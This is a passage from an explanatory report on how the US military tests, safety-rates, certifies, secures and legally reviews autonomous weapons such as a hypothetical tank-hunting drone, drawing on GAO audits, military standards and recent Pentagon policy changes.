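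For autonomous weapons, the gap in oversight of fast acquisition routes may matter more than the total number of staff. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes, which aim to deliver within five years. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests (the latter measure what a weapon does to targets and what enemy fire does to the weapon). If an autonomous weapon is off the list, the directive still requires operational tests, but the service plans, runs and judges them without needing the director to approve the plan. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding middle-tier programmes to the office's legal duties.

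The office has also lost its deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career civil servants. They could deal with the generals in charge of weapons programmes on more equal terms, and they provided continuity when directors changed. The director has told GAO that he is trying to create senior supervisory posts one level lower. The people in these posts will know the weapons just as well, but they may find it harder to tell a general that a weapon is not ready.

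The public can now see less of the office's work. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to perform the director's duties, signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By 31 July, according to the lawmakers, every unclassified annual report was gone from the office's website. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and the lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports. Keeping a weapon's specific weaknesses from an enemy is reasonable, but the missing reports were all unclassified.

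### Ten AI projects under audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) also examines how the department manages the risks of its AI projects, using ten of them. A Senate committee requested the review, which concerns Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy enough for troops to adopt quickly. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

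Six of the ten respondents said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. A team that has identified risks can test for them. The four negative answers are harder to interpret. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so some teams may not have looked for risks yet. Four respondents also said that no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. If a project's requirements omit a property such as reliability in unfamiliar conditions, developmental testers may have no reason to measure it.

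Seven of the ten respondents expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and the other three did not know. If a service tests a weapon only briefly because it plans to monitor it closely after deployment, it needs to know that someone will do that monitoring.

Nine of the ten teams had set up an oversight body or begun to. GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey therefore cannot show how common these gaps are, or whether weapons have more of them than office software.

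There are few central staff who could help. The Responsible AI Division, which has filled only three of its ten posts, is also responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring. Officials thought it unlikely to fill more posts during a restructuring. A council for sharing solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during this gap that more collaboration could have eased. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished.

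Directive 3000.09 makes that plan part of weapons approval. Testers must confirm that AI is "robust" as the plan defines it, and the senior reviewers must verify that a weapon with AI is consistent with the plan. The plan can still work with three people in Washington, because it leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, and a large central office could easily have added delay. But six of the ten respondents said that shared resources and good practices would help them, and a service's testers are most likely to need advice on its first learned targeting system.

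The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth said in a January speech, quoted in the NPR report, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He could be right about a particular weapon, but to know, he would need an estimate of how often it goes wrong, which can come only from tests or accidents.

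### Where tests can be shorter

Bringing testers in at the start is probably the easiest way to save time. They can point out requirements that can't be tested, or put recording equipment into the design so that every flight yields usable data. In a December 2025 study, GAO recommended that the department's policies require early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing, and continual input from users. The department agreed fully with seven of the study's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, it had not addressed any of them.

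Cutting trials can also be harmless if they would have repeated each other. Fifty more flights over the same dry field add little when testers need to know how the drone behaves in a forest. A service can also stop testing early if the drone performs badly. Three wrong attacks in the first 30 flights are strong evidence that the failure rate is above 1 in 100, so the service can return the drone to its engineers without another 270 flights.

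Good results don't shorten testing in the same way. Without other evidence, 300 clean flights can't provide as much assurance as 3,000, however they are scheduled. A service that wants to stop at 300 should say that it accepts an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. The officials who approve the drone can then decide whether that is acceptable for its targets. They might approve its use against ships at sea but not near villages.

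Simulation can only partly overcome this limit. A computer can run a million flights overnight, and a million runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. If the programmers left mud off the simulated tanks, the runs provide no evidence about muddy ones. Simulation is more trustworthy for physics that engineers understand well, such as how the drone turns in wind, than for recognising objects in real camera images.

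Simulation is very useful for deciding where to fly. Engineers can search a million simulated flights for the conditions in which the drone comes closest to a mistake, then use their 300 real flights to test those conditions. They can also have the simulator predict the result of each real flight in advance. If the predictions are accurate across many different conditions, officials have some reason to trust the simulator for conditions between those tested. GAO recommended wider use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. Officials would need comparisons of this kind before relying on such a model. If a service drops the real flights because the simulation went well, it can no longer find out whether the simulation was wrong.

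Services can save range time by combining developmental and operational tests, so that engineers and independent testers collect data from the same flights. This loses nothing if ordinary troops operate the drone, the conditions are realistic, and the independent testers receive all the raw data and write their own report. It works less well when the manufacturer's engineers help the troops, since no engineer will be there in combat.

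Combined tests also tend to happen while the design is still changing. If the service makes 300 flights without a failure but spreads them evenly over six versions of the recognition software, only 50 of them tested the version that troops will receive. Those 50 flights support a claim that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Earlier flights may still count as tests of parts that stayed the same, such as the engine. A service that accepts another's test data also needs to check which parts are the same. A service can avoid most of the problem by freezing the software before the flights it intends to count.

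Engineers can learn from combat how a real enemy jams and deceives the drone, but it is hard to measure there how often the drone attacks the wrong target. The drone destroys itself, the radio link may be down, and often nobody can visit the site to see what it hit. A unit might record 300 missions with no known failures but have reliable information on only 40, which would support an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the failure rate. The other 260 are unlikely to be typical, because heavy jamming both cuts the video link and makes mistakes more likely. Failures during a combat trial can also harm bystanders.

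A service could get much of the benefit of realistic testing without most of the danger by installing recognition software in a semi-autonomous drone as a recorder that cannot start an attack. An operator would choose every target as usual while the software logged what it would have attacked, and analysts would later compare the two lists. A few hundred missions could yield many thousands of real objects under real camouflage, including civilian vehicles that the software would have struck. The analysts would have to label those objects carefully, since operators make mistakes too. The log also could not show how the drone would fly its own attack or how troops would supervise it, so the service would still need operational tests of the complete weapon before letting the software choose targets.

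## Weapon safety and cybersecurity approval

A drone needs separate approvals for weapon safety and cybersecurity. For the first, officials decide whether the rate at which it attacks the wrong thing, which tests can estimate roughly, is acceptable. For the second, they judge how likely an enemy is to break into the drone's software and make that rate much worse. Weapons exempt from senior review also need both approvals, because the safety and cybersecurity requirements in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

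### From a list of hazards to a signature

Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out how engineers assess and reduce a weapon's safety risks. They list its hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap (an event that unintentionally kills or injures people or damages property or the environment). They rate each hazard by how severe the mishap could be and how likely it is. They then reduce the risk, check that the reduction works, and record the results in a tracking system open to both the manufacturer and the government. An official must accept any remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it, even in a test.

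A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could disable someone partially and permanently, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm. The probability scale runs from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

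| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating determines who may accept the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, an executive overseeing several programmes a serious one, and the service's acquisition chief a high one. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree to any serious or high risk. One weapon may need several acceptances during its life. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing from a defence industry association, treats tests, fielding and the period after fielding as separate occasions for accepting risk.

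Engineers must try the most reliable remedies first. Ideally, they choose a design without the hazard. If they cannot, the next options, in order, are to alter the design to reduce the risk, add devices that interrupt a mishap, and add warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

### A bus that looks like a tank

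If the tank-hunting drone mistook a bus for a tank and attacked it, the attack would fit the definition of a mishap, because nobody intended to kill the passengers. An amendment of September 2023 makes it harder to leave such a hazard off the list. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among those a programme should identify. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment sought features such as a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power.

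The severity is catastrophic, so the rating depends on the probability. In an example scale in the standard's appendix, "occasional" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over the life of an item, and "remote" means between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The drone destroys itself when it attacks, so its life is roughly one mission. The earlier test results then translate directly into ratings:

- 300 flights without a wrong attack support a rate below 1 in 100, which is occasional, so the risk is high.
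- 3,000 such flights support a rate below 1 in 1,000, which is remote, so the risk is serious.
- About 3 million such flights would support "improbable" and a medium risk.

Flight tests alone therefore can't realistically reduce this risk to a level that the programme manager is allowed to accept. Engineers need a design change, such as a radar that must also identify a tank before the drone dives. If the camera causes a wrong attack in 1 mission in 100, and the radar fails to catch 1 in 20 of those mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000, and the risk falls from high to serious. But if the camera and the radar both tend to mistake a large metal harvester for a tank, the radar will help much less, so testers have to try them together.

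Engineers who agree on a mishap rate can still reach two different risk ratings, because the standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. At a rate of 1 in 2,000 missions, a wrong attack by any one drone is "remote". Over 10,000 missions the service should expect about five wrong attacks, which fits the fleet description of "occasional" ("will occur several times"). The risk is therefore serious for the single drone and high for the fleet. Programmes must document any numerical definitions of probability they use, and an official who accepts a risk should check which description the engineers chose.

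A more junior official can accept a risk with a milder rating, so a programme office that is short of time has a reason to seek one. Instead of adding the radar, the office could argue that only one mission in 20 will pass near a civilian vehicle. If every test flight had such a vehicle nearby, this argument also lowers the estimated probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, without any change to the drone. The argument is sound if troops will use the drone only over empty desert. If a later commander sends it over a town, the rating no longer holds, and the official who accepted a serious risk has in effect accepted a high one. The acceptance should therefore state the places and conditions on which the rating depends.

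### Why autonomy raises the software's grade

Engineers can use records of similar bolts to estimate how often a bolt will break. They have no such records for newly written software, so under the standard they grade it by how much harm it could do and how much control it has. The table shows the grades for a hazard that could kill someone.

| What the software controls | Example in a drone | Grade | Required safety work |
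|---|---|---|---|
| It acts, and nobody can safely step in | It picks a tank and dives without a radio link | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| It acts, but an operator or an independent safeguard has time to step in | It picks a tank and an operator can stop the dive | 1 | The same |
| It issues a command that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | It proposes a tank and an operator must approve | 2 | The same, without analysing the code |
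| It informs a decision, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | It marks vehicles on a planning map | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| It has no effect on safety | It counts flight hours | 5 | None |

Grade 4, which requires only safety testing, applies to less severe hazards. For a deadly hazard, the grade rises when the operator stops approving each attack, but it rises no further if the operator also loses the ability to stop an attack. The safety standard uses "semi-autonomous" for the second row, so an operator-supervised drone, which Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous, may run software that safety engineers call semi-autonomous.

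Some drones have a hunting mode that doctrine forbids crews to use. The standard requires engineers to assess hazards in every mode, so they must analyse the code for hunting even if an operator approves each target in normal use. A careful safety review could therefore expose a mode that the service overlooked when it classified the weapon. The standard also has grades for software that only informs a decision. If a contract requires the standard, advisory targeting software should get some safety analysis even though the directive does not cover it.

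The required work suits ordinary software better than learned target recognition, because reading a recognition program's code reveals little about what it will identify as a tank. Green noted in 2023 that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A revision was under way, and a 2024 briefing by DeLuca lists the Pentagon's AI office among the participants. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the September 2023 edition as the most current. Until the revision is published, engineers have to decide for themselves how to supplement code analysis, for example by checking the training images and trying to fool the software.

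Programmes may leave the required work unfinished, but they must record the consequence. If any grade 1 work is missing, the software's contribution to risk counts as high, and the manager must either pay for the work or prepare a request for someone to accept a high risk. Smith cites a similar rule from a joint software safety handbook. When engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause a mishap, they must assume the software will fail unless they have analysis that supports a lower probability of failure. These rules suit a service in a hurry because missing evidence makes the rating worse, and they fail only if somebody has already graded the software too low.

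### The boards that examine fuzes and firing software

Each service has specialists who check the programme's safety work. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) names four boards: the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, the Navy Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and two Air Force boards, one for non-nuclear munitions and one for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The Air Force created the predecessor of its munitions board in September 1965, four months after a disaster at Bien Hoa air base in Vietnam.

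Much of the boards' work concerns the fuze, the device that keeps a warhead from exploding until it should. A fuze normally has at least two independent safety features that respond to different signs of a real launch, so that a dropped crate or one electrical fault cannot arm it. The boards also check for safe separation, which means the warhead stays unarmed until it is far enough from the people who launched it. These safeguards are harder to build into small drones than into artillery shells. A fired shell accelerates violently, which a fuze can easily detect, while a drone may take off gently and may return with its warhead.

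The boards rely on expert panels for some of this work. A Navy presentation to the NDIA describes one panel for safety-critical software and another for fuzes and arming devices. The software panel matters more as weapons become autonomous, because software may issue the arm and fire commands that an operator used to give.

A board is less certain to examine the misidentified bus. The Air Force requires its munitions board to analyse "inadvertent warhead detonation", but it is unclear whether this covers a warhead that explodes on command above the wrong vehicle. The software experts may raise the problem. If they don't, and the programme left misidentification off its hazard list, only the testers, the lawyers and, if the weapon is not exempt, the senior reviewers could still notice it before fielding.

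Reviews can be shortened without losing evidence when the delay comes from scheduling. According to an Army briefing published by the NDIA, the Army's fuze board holds reviews quarterly, so a programme that narrowly misses one may wait three months. For weapons that several services will use, the boards can meet together, hold the review by video or work by correspondence, and they review urgent weapons first. The programme must normally submit its data at least 45 days before a full joint meeting, which gives members time to read it.

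Services can also reuse earlier approvals. In a joint review of a changed weapon, the boards re-examine only the changed parts and any others whose safety the change affects, though they must consider the effect on the whole weapon. They may accept old test results that are still relevant. This saves a lot of work if the affected parts are correctly identified. A new battery, for example, can affect the fuze if a drop in voltage resets the arming software. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the fuze safety standard, requires services to present new applications of existing designs to their boards, so a service could not rely on a fuze's old certificate when moving it from a rocket to a drone.

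### Releases that were meant to be temporary

In a memorandum of 13 November 2025, the Department of the Air Force (2025) created a quicker route for munitions needed too urgently to wait for full certification. The chair of the munitions board signs a document that lists each hazard of the munition, any existing safeguards and how often the hazard is likely to occur, for example per use. Aircraft engineers and others outside the board assess how those hazards affect the aircraft that will carry the munition, and an operational official accepts the remaining risk. The service may then test the munition or field it temporarily.

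This is much better than a waiver, because the people who accept the risk receive a written account of what the board does and doesn't know. Aircraft engineers may lower the estimated chance of a mishap if procedures on the aircraft make one less likely, but they need the chair's written agreement to lower the board's probability for the munition itself. A programme office therefore cannot get a milder rating just by asking more lenient engineers.

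The time limit is weaker, because it requires the programme manager only to "pursue" full certification within 180 days, not to obtain it. A manager who cannot meet that deadline must consult the chair, but the memorandum does not limit how long the temporary use can then continue. After three extensions of 180 days, the munition would have been in use for almost two years on evidence that the board considered incomplete at the start. The chair could prevent this by agreeing to an extension only if the programme had completed some of the missing tests since the previous extension.

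The memorandum was due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force revised the underlying instruction sooner, so the urgent route remains available after November 2026 only if the Air Force has renewed it or written it into the permanent rules.

### What an intruder could change

The safety calculation for the bus depends on the drone running the software that testers examined. An intruder who changes one file so that the drone treats lorries as tanks could make a wrong attack almost certain, even if the fuze, engine and guidance all work. The directive therefore requires protection against tampering and intrusion in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an unauthorised person could cause.

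An enemy can also mislead a drone without breaking into it. False satellite navigation signals could shift the drone's estimated position by five kilometres, so that it searches a village instead of the battlefield its operator marked. An enemy who captures a drone could copy its recognition software and test camouflage patterns against it until one works. Designers can make this harder by encrypting the software and having the drone erase it if someone opens the casing.

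The official who approves a system's cybersecurity looks mainly at its computers and network connections. A painted decoy or a false navigation signal can fool a system without anyone hacking into it, so this approval may provide little evidence of how the system handles either. The directive requires the services to design AI in weapons to withstand spoofing, and testers to check that it does.

### One assessment or continuous authorisation

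The formal cybersecurity approval is the authority to operate, which an authorising official signs on behalf of a service or agency. Under the department's long-standing Risk Management Framework, the system's team works out how much harm a loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability would cause and chooses protections from a standard catalogue. Assessors check whether the protections work. The official reads their findings and the plan for fixing remaining weaknesses, then approves the system, with or without conditions, or refuses. An approval normally lasts up to three years.

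A drone updated weekly would go through about 150 versions before a three-year approval expired. If every important change needed a new assessment, engineers might delay security fixes to avoid the paperwork. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a newer framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation, constant monitoring and reuse of earlier approvals. It has five phases, from design to operations.

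The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, takes the same approach to software. It favours continuous authorisation, in which an official approves how a team builds, checks and monitors its software, so that the team can release new versions without separate approval for each. Automated tools examine every change and monitor the software in use. Developers must run tests and security scans continuously instead of leaving them as final checks, and the department's components must delegate decisions to the lowest practical level.

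This can be safer than a check every three years, because the team may find and fix a new weakness within hours. But automated scans mostly look for known kinds of fault, and a list in which somebody has mislabelled lorries as tanks may contain no security flaw. The instruction also requires a verifiable record of where software came from and how developers built it. This record can reveal that someone swapped a file after the build, but not that someone put misleading pictures into the training images beforehand. The department has kept periodic, independent government cyber tests alongside the automated checks, and the testers could look for this kind of tampering.

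Reciprocity also saves time by letting one official accept evidence from another office's assessment. Under the instruction, authorising officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". The shared evidence includes a list of the software's components, scan results and known remaining weaknesses. A second team would learn little by repeating the scans on the same version of the software. The counter-drone order of September 2026 applies similar reasoning to repeat safety reviews.

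An official can sometimes reuse the evidence behind an earlier cybersecurity approval even when the approval itself doesn't cover the new use. Suppose the Army approves a drone's control tablet for a closed network, and the Navy then connects the same tablet to a ship. The Army's scans are still valid, but an intruder who gets into the tablet might now reach the ship's other systems. The Navy official should accept the scans and assess the new connection separately. The same applies if a colonel approves a small drone for a closed network and another unit later wants to connect it to a wider one.

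The instruction does not apply to software paid for from research and early prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype drone may therefore reach its first mission with software written under looser rules, and the team would have to produce the missing evidence quickly or ask for an exception.

### When AI writes the changes

The instruction also covers code written with AI tools. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that officials consider these tools a major help to speed and quality but hold developers fully accountable for the result. AI-generated code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. In the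 drone, these functions would include arming the warhead and deciding whether to dive.

The rule sets no standard for how thorough the human review must be, and it does not require the reviewer to be independent of the team that wants the change. If an AI tool rewrites 6,000 lines of the drone's attack software overnight and a careful engineer can check 300 lines an hour, the review would take 20 hours. If a manager expects the update by lunchtime, the reviewer will approve the code after only skimming it. Teams can reduce the review work by keeping the arming and attack functions in a small, separate part of the program that AI tools rarely need to change. This would also make the safety board's work easier.

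Retraining the drone's recognition software may not trigger this review, because it changes what the drone will attack without anyone writing code in the usual sense. The instruction's broader rules for AI still require teams to set measurable benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them in use. A model retrained every night could therefore be deployed after an automatic test without anyone reviewing the change. Whether that is safe depends on the benchmark. If it contains no pictures of buses, the new version can pass while mistaking more buses for tanks. The people responsible for the drone's hazard list should help choose the pictures, since they already know which mistakes could kill people.

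## Legal review of the weapon

A lawyer must decide whether a drone is a lawful weapon for its intended use, even after officials have accepted the risk that it will attack a bus and are satisfied that nobody can tamper with its software. The lawyer does not decide whether any particular strike will be lawful. A soldier can use a lawful weapon, such as an ordinary rifle, to commit a war crime, and a commander can judge a strike only after learning what the target is and who is near it.

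### Where the duty comes from

Directive 5000.01, the Defense Department's policy on acquisition, requires an authorised lawyer to review every weapon the department intends to acquire. Directive 2311.01 sets up the wider programme for following the law of war, the international rules on how wars may be fought. The services' regulations assign the reviews, and the department's Law of War Manual explains what the lawyer should consider.

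The Department of Defense (2017) described its legal reviews of weapons in answers to a questionnaire from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. Each service's most senior uniformed lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, was responsible for most reviews. In the Air Force, the civilian general counsel reviewed weapons from the most secret programmes.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it had already set up formal reviews in 1974. The Department of Defense regards the reviews as a best practice but denies that customary international law, which can bind countries without a treaty, requires them. It cited a 2006 Red Cross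 study that listed only nine countries with such a process.

The US duty to review weapons therefore rests mainly on the department's policy, which the department can change. A banned weapon would still be unlawful without a review, but in the department's view, skipping the review would not itself break international law.

### What the lawyer considers

The Law of War Manual gives three grounds for prohibiting a weapon: its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, it is inherently indiscriminate, or it belongs to a class that a specific rule bans.

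For the tank-hunting drone, two of these are fairly easy. Superfluous injury means suffering beyond what military necessity justifies, and an ordinary explosive warhead causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. Specific bans cover weapons such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. No treaty that binds the United States bans autonomous weapons as a class.

The difficult question is whether the drone is inherently indiscriminate. Under the manual, a weapon is unlawful on this ground if using it would *necessarily* break the rule against attacking civilians or the rule against civilian harm that is excessive for the expected military advantage. The manual's example is the bombs Japan attached to free-floating balloons in the Second World War, which nobody could steer towards a military target. Few modern weapons are that indiscriminate. A drone that reliably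 finds tanks in an empty desert passes this test, even if it could not do so in a town.

The lawyer must therefore also consider how the service plans to use the weapon. If the weapon is not prohibited, the lawyer checks whether any restrictions apply to its type, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. But the lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone. An opinion that the drone is lawful in open country protects people in towns only if someone with authority turns it into an order, or if commanders use the drone only in the conditions it was tested in, as Directive 3000.09 requires.

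### What autonomy adds

For a guided bomb, the lawyer mainly needs to know how close it lands to where the crew aimed. The tank-hunting drone, however, can hit the exact centre of a vehicle and still have chosen the wrong one. The Navy's rules, as the department described them in 2017, required comparing a new weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed. Comparing the drone with a homing missile whose target a pilot picked would not show how well the drone picks its own targets.

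The lawyer has to know how often the software makes mistakes and where troops will use it, because software that is discriminating in one place can be indiscriminate in another. The last two columns of the table assume that the software recognises 90 per cent of the tanks in view. They show what share of the objects it identifies as tanks would be civilian vehicles, at two error rates.

| Place | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | If it mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank | If it mistakes 1 in 100 |
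|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open battlefield | 20 | 20 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Busy road near the front | 5 | 200 | 4% | 31% |
| Town | 1 | 2,000 | 69% | 96% |

If targeting software mistook one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, most of the "tanks" it found in a town with more than 1,000 civilian vehicles per tank would be civilian vehicles. A legal opinion that covers "enemy tanks" without specifying where troops may use the software against them is therefore nearly useless.

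The law sets no maximum error rate for recognising targets. The Department of Defense stressed that international law generally does not set reliability standards for weapons, and cited certain mines as an exception. Under a protocol that binds the United States, no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery may still work after 120 days. Target recognition has no similar limit, so two careful lawyers could read the same test report and disagree about whether the drone is lawful on the busy road.

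### The preliminary and final reviews

An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval gets two legal reviews. Lawyers complete a preliminary one before formal development, when they have only a design and a plan for using it. They might point out that a drone needs a way for operators to mark towns as forbidden areas, which engineers can still add easily. Before fielding, lawyers review the finished weapon with the test results.

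The department's general counsel coordinates on both reviews but has no vote in the senior approval. The general counsel and the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs each have a representative on the working group.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a preliminary legal review for weapons that are exempt from senior approval. According to the department's 2017 answers, its policy generally did not specify at what stage lawyers must review a weapon. A service could therefore wait until it was ready to buy the weapon.

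Waiving senior approval has a similar effect, because it also waives the requirements for a preliminary review and coordination with the general counsel. The general counsel can still give guidance on significant legal issues, but the service's own lawyers may be the only ones who examine the weapon.

### What a lawyer can do with thin evidence

The lawyers who review a weapon depend on information from testers and programme offices. The department's general policy left the services to decide what that information must include. In 2017 the Navy had the most demanding list: a full description of the weapon, exactly how the service would use it, its accuracy, its effects on people and objects, and any test data. The Army's regulation, then almost 40 years old, required a general description and described tests as "acceptable". In 2019 the Army replaced it with a version that also covers cyber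 weapons, which is listed in GlobalSpec's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*.

If a service has tested its recognition software on 300 different civilian vehicles without a mistake, the earlier rule for clean tests supports an error rate below about 1 in 100. The lawyer must therefore allow that almost a third of the "tanks" the drone finds on the busy road could be civilian vehicles. If the service had tested 3,000 vehicles without a mistake, the figure would be about 4 per cent.

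If the service stops at 300, the lawyer can ask for more tests, object, or approve the weapon only for the open battlefield. The lawyer can also make up for the missing evidence by assuming that an operator will watch the drone's video and stop a wrong attack. That assumption needs testing too, because the operator may have only three seconds to react, or may have no video under jamming.

Cutting testing weakens the legal review even if the lawyers have as much time as before, because more time would not help them estimate an error rate that nobody has measured.

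The department's view of testing makes this problem easier to overlook. In 2017 it wrote that testing is prudent military practice but that international law generally does not require it. It also wrote that poor technical performance would not generally make a fielded weapon illegal or call for a new legal review. That position is reasonable for a missile that fails to fire. But if a drone in service misidentifies far more vehicles than its tests suggested, the lawyer's opinion about where it can tell tanks from civilian vehicles is out of date, even though nobody has modified the drone.

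### Changed weapons and shared reviews

Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of both the acquisition and the intended modification of a weapon. It does not define how large a modification must be to require review, and in 2017 the department wrote only that a new review "may be warranted", depending on the extent of the modification. Enabling the drone to attack artillery or people plainly calls for a new review, but replacing the battery does not unless it changes how the weapon is used.

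Retrained software is harder to review because engineers may change it every week, and no lawyer can write a new opinion each time. A lawyer could instead approve a range of versions in advance. The opinion might cover any version that makes no more than a stated number of mistakes on a fixed set of images that the developers never see, as long as the targets and places stay the same. A version outside those limits would go back to the lawyer.

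Services can save work by sharing reviews. According to the Department of Defense, its lawyers often exchange opinions on similar weapons and ask other legal offices to concur. A service that decides to acquire a weapon another service has reviewed still needs its own review, but this can be short if the weapon and its use are identical, since the lawyer can adopt the earlier analysis. For example, if the Army's opinion covers a drone that hunts tanks in open country and the Marines want to use it to hunt tanks around a port, the Marines' lawyer can reuse the description of the drone but needs new evidence about traffic in ports.

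The Department of Defense told SIPRI that it had no fast track for legal review, and that weapons bought through its quicker procedures for urgent purchases still had to be reviewed.

### Changes to the military's legal offices

The main rules have changed less than the offices that apply them. In August 2026, the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still listed the 2020 editions of Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01. The Law of War Manual dates from 2015, and The Debrief's *U.S. Law of War Gets a Reboot* covers the manual's third update.

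Defense One (2026) reports that Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in his first weeks in office in 2025 and called them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". The advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) mentions only the Army and Air Force firings. These lawyers' offices review weapons, and a successor might hesitate to object to a drone that the secretary wants quickly. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders probably would not know, because the department generally keeps its legal reviews confidential.

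On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to divide legal work more clearly between uniformed lawyers and civilian general counsels. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) recommends giving the law of armed conflict to the uniformed lawyers, and acquisition and procurement law to the civilians. It does not mention weapons reviews, which apply the law of armed conflict to an acquisition, so either group could claim them or leave them to the other.

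Hegseth cited duplicated work and blurred responsibilities, and he required the services to preserve the uniformed lawyers' independence under the law. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reports that some current and former military lawyers nevertheless feared he would gut legal oversight. Either office could review weapons if its lawyers know the law of war and can refuse a programme manager. The services could easily prevent confusion by naming the responsible office in their regulations.

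Staffing may matter more in practice. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the administration had moved dozens of military lawyers to temporary jobs, such as immigration judge. A proposal in Congress would have the Government Accountability Office study the effect on readiness and morale, according to Novelly's *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*. It is not public whether any of the lawyers who moved had reviewed weapons.

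The chairman's legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, is also leaving, nearly a year before his term ends. He cited personal reasons, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026). His office holds one of the two legal seats on the autonomous weapons working group. More changes may follow. Hegseth announced a panel in May to examine the military legal system, and in early November the department still described a review of that system as "forthcoming", according to *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (Semblen, 2026).

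### Whether the existing review is enough

The Department of Defense holds that its ordinary legal review can handle autonomous weapons. The law of war mostly consists of prohibitions, so a weapon is not illegal just because it is new. The department also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. Guided bombs miss less often than unguided ones, and automatic defences that shoot down incoming rockets give commanders time, so they can avoid firing back hastily into a populated area. A ban on all weapons that choose their own targets would also cover those defences.

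Critics think lawyers cannot determine whether such a weapon will behave predictably. A review relies on tests under known conditions, but the drone will encounter vehicles, weather and enemy tricks that the tests did not include. Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 directive requires only "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, while the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". The group wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

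The department's examples are good evidence that autonomy can be lawful, but they come from fairly predictable settings. An incoming rocket is much harder to mistake for a bus than a tank is, and a person has already chosen a guided bomb's target. The examples are little evidence that a drone searching a busy road for targets would be lawful. The critics are right that a review cannot guarantee how such a drone will behave, but lawyers can refuse to approve it for places where testers have not measured its mistakes. Even under a treaty banning unpredictable weapons, somebody would need those measurements to determine which weapons were predictable enough to keep.

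## Permission to use the system, and changes after fielding

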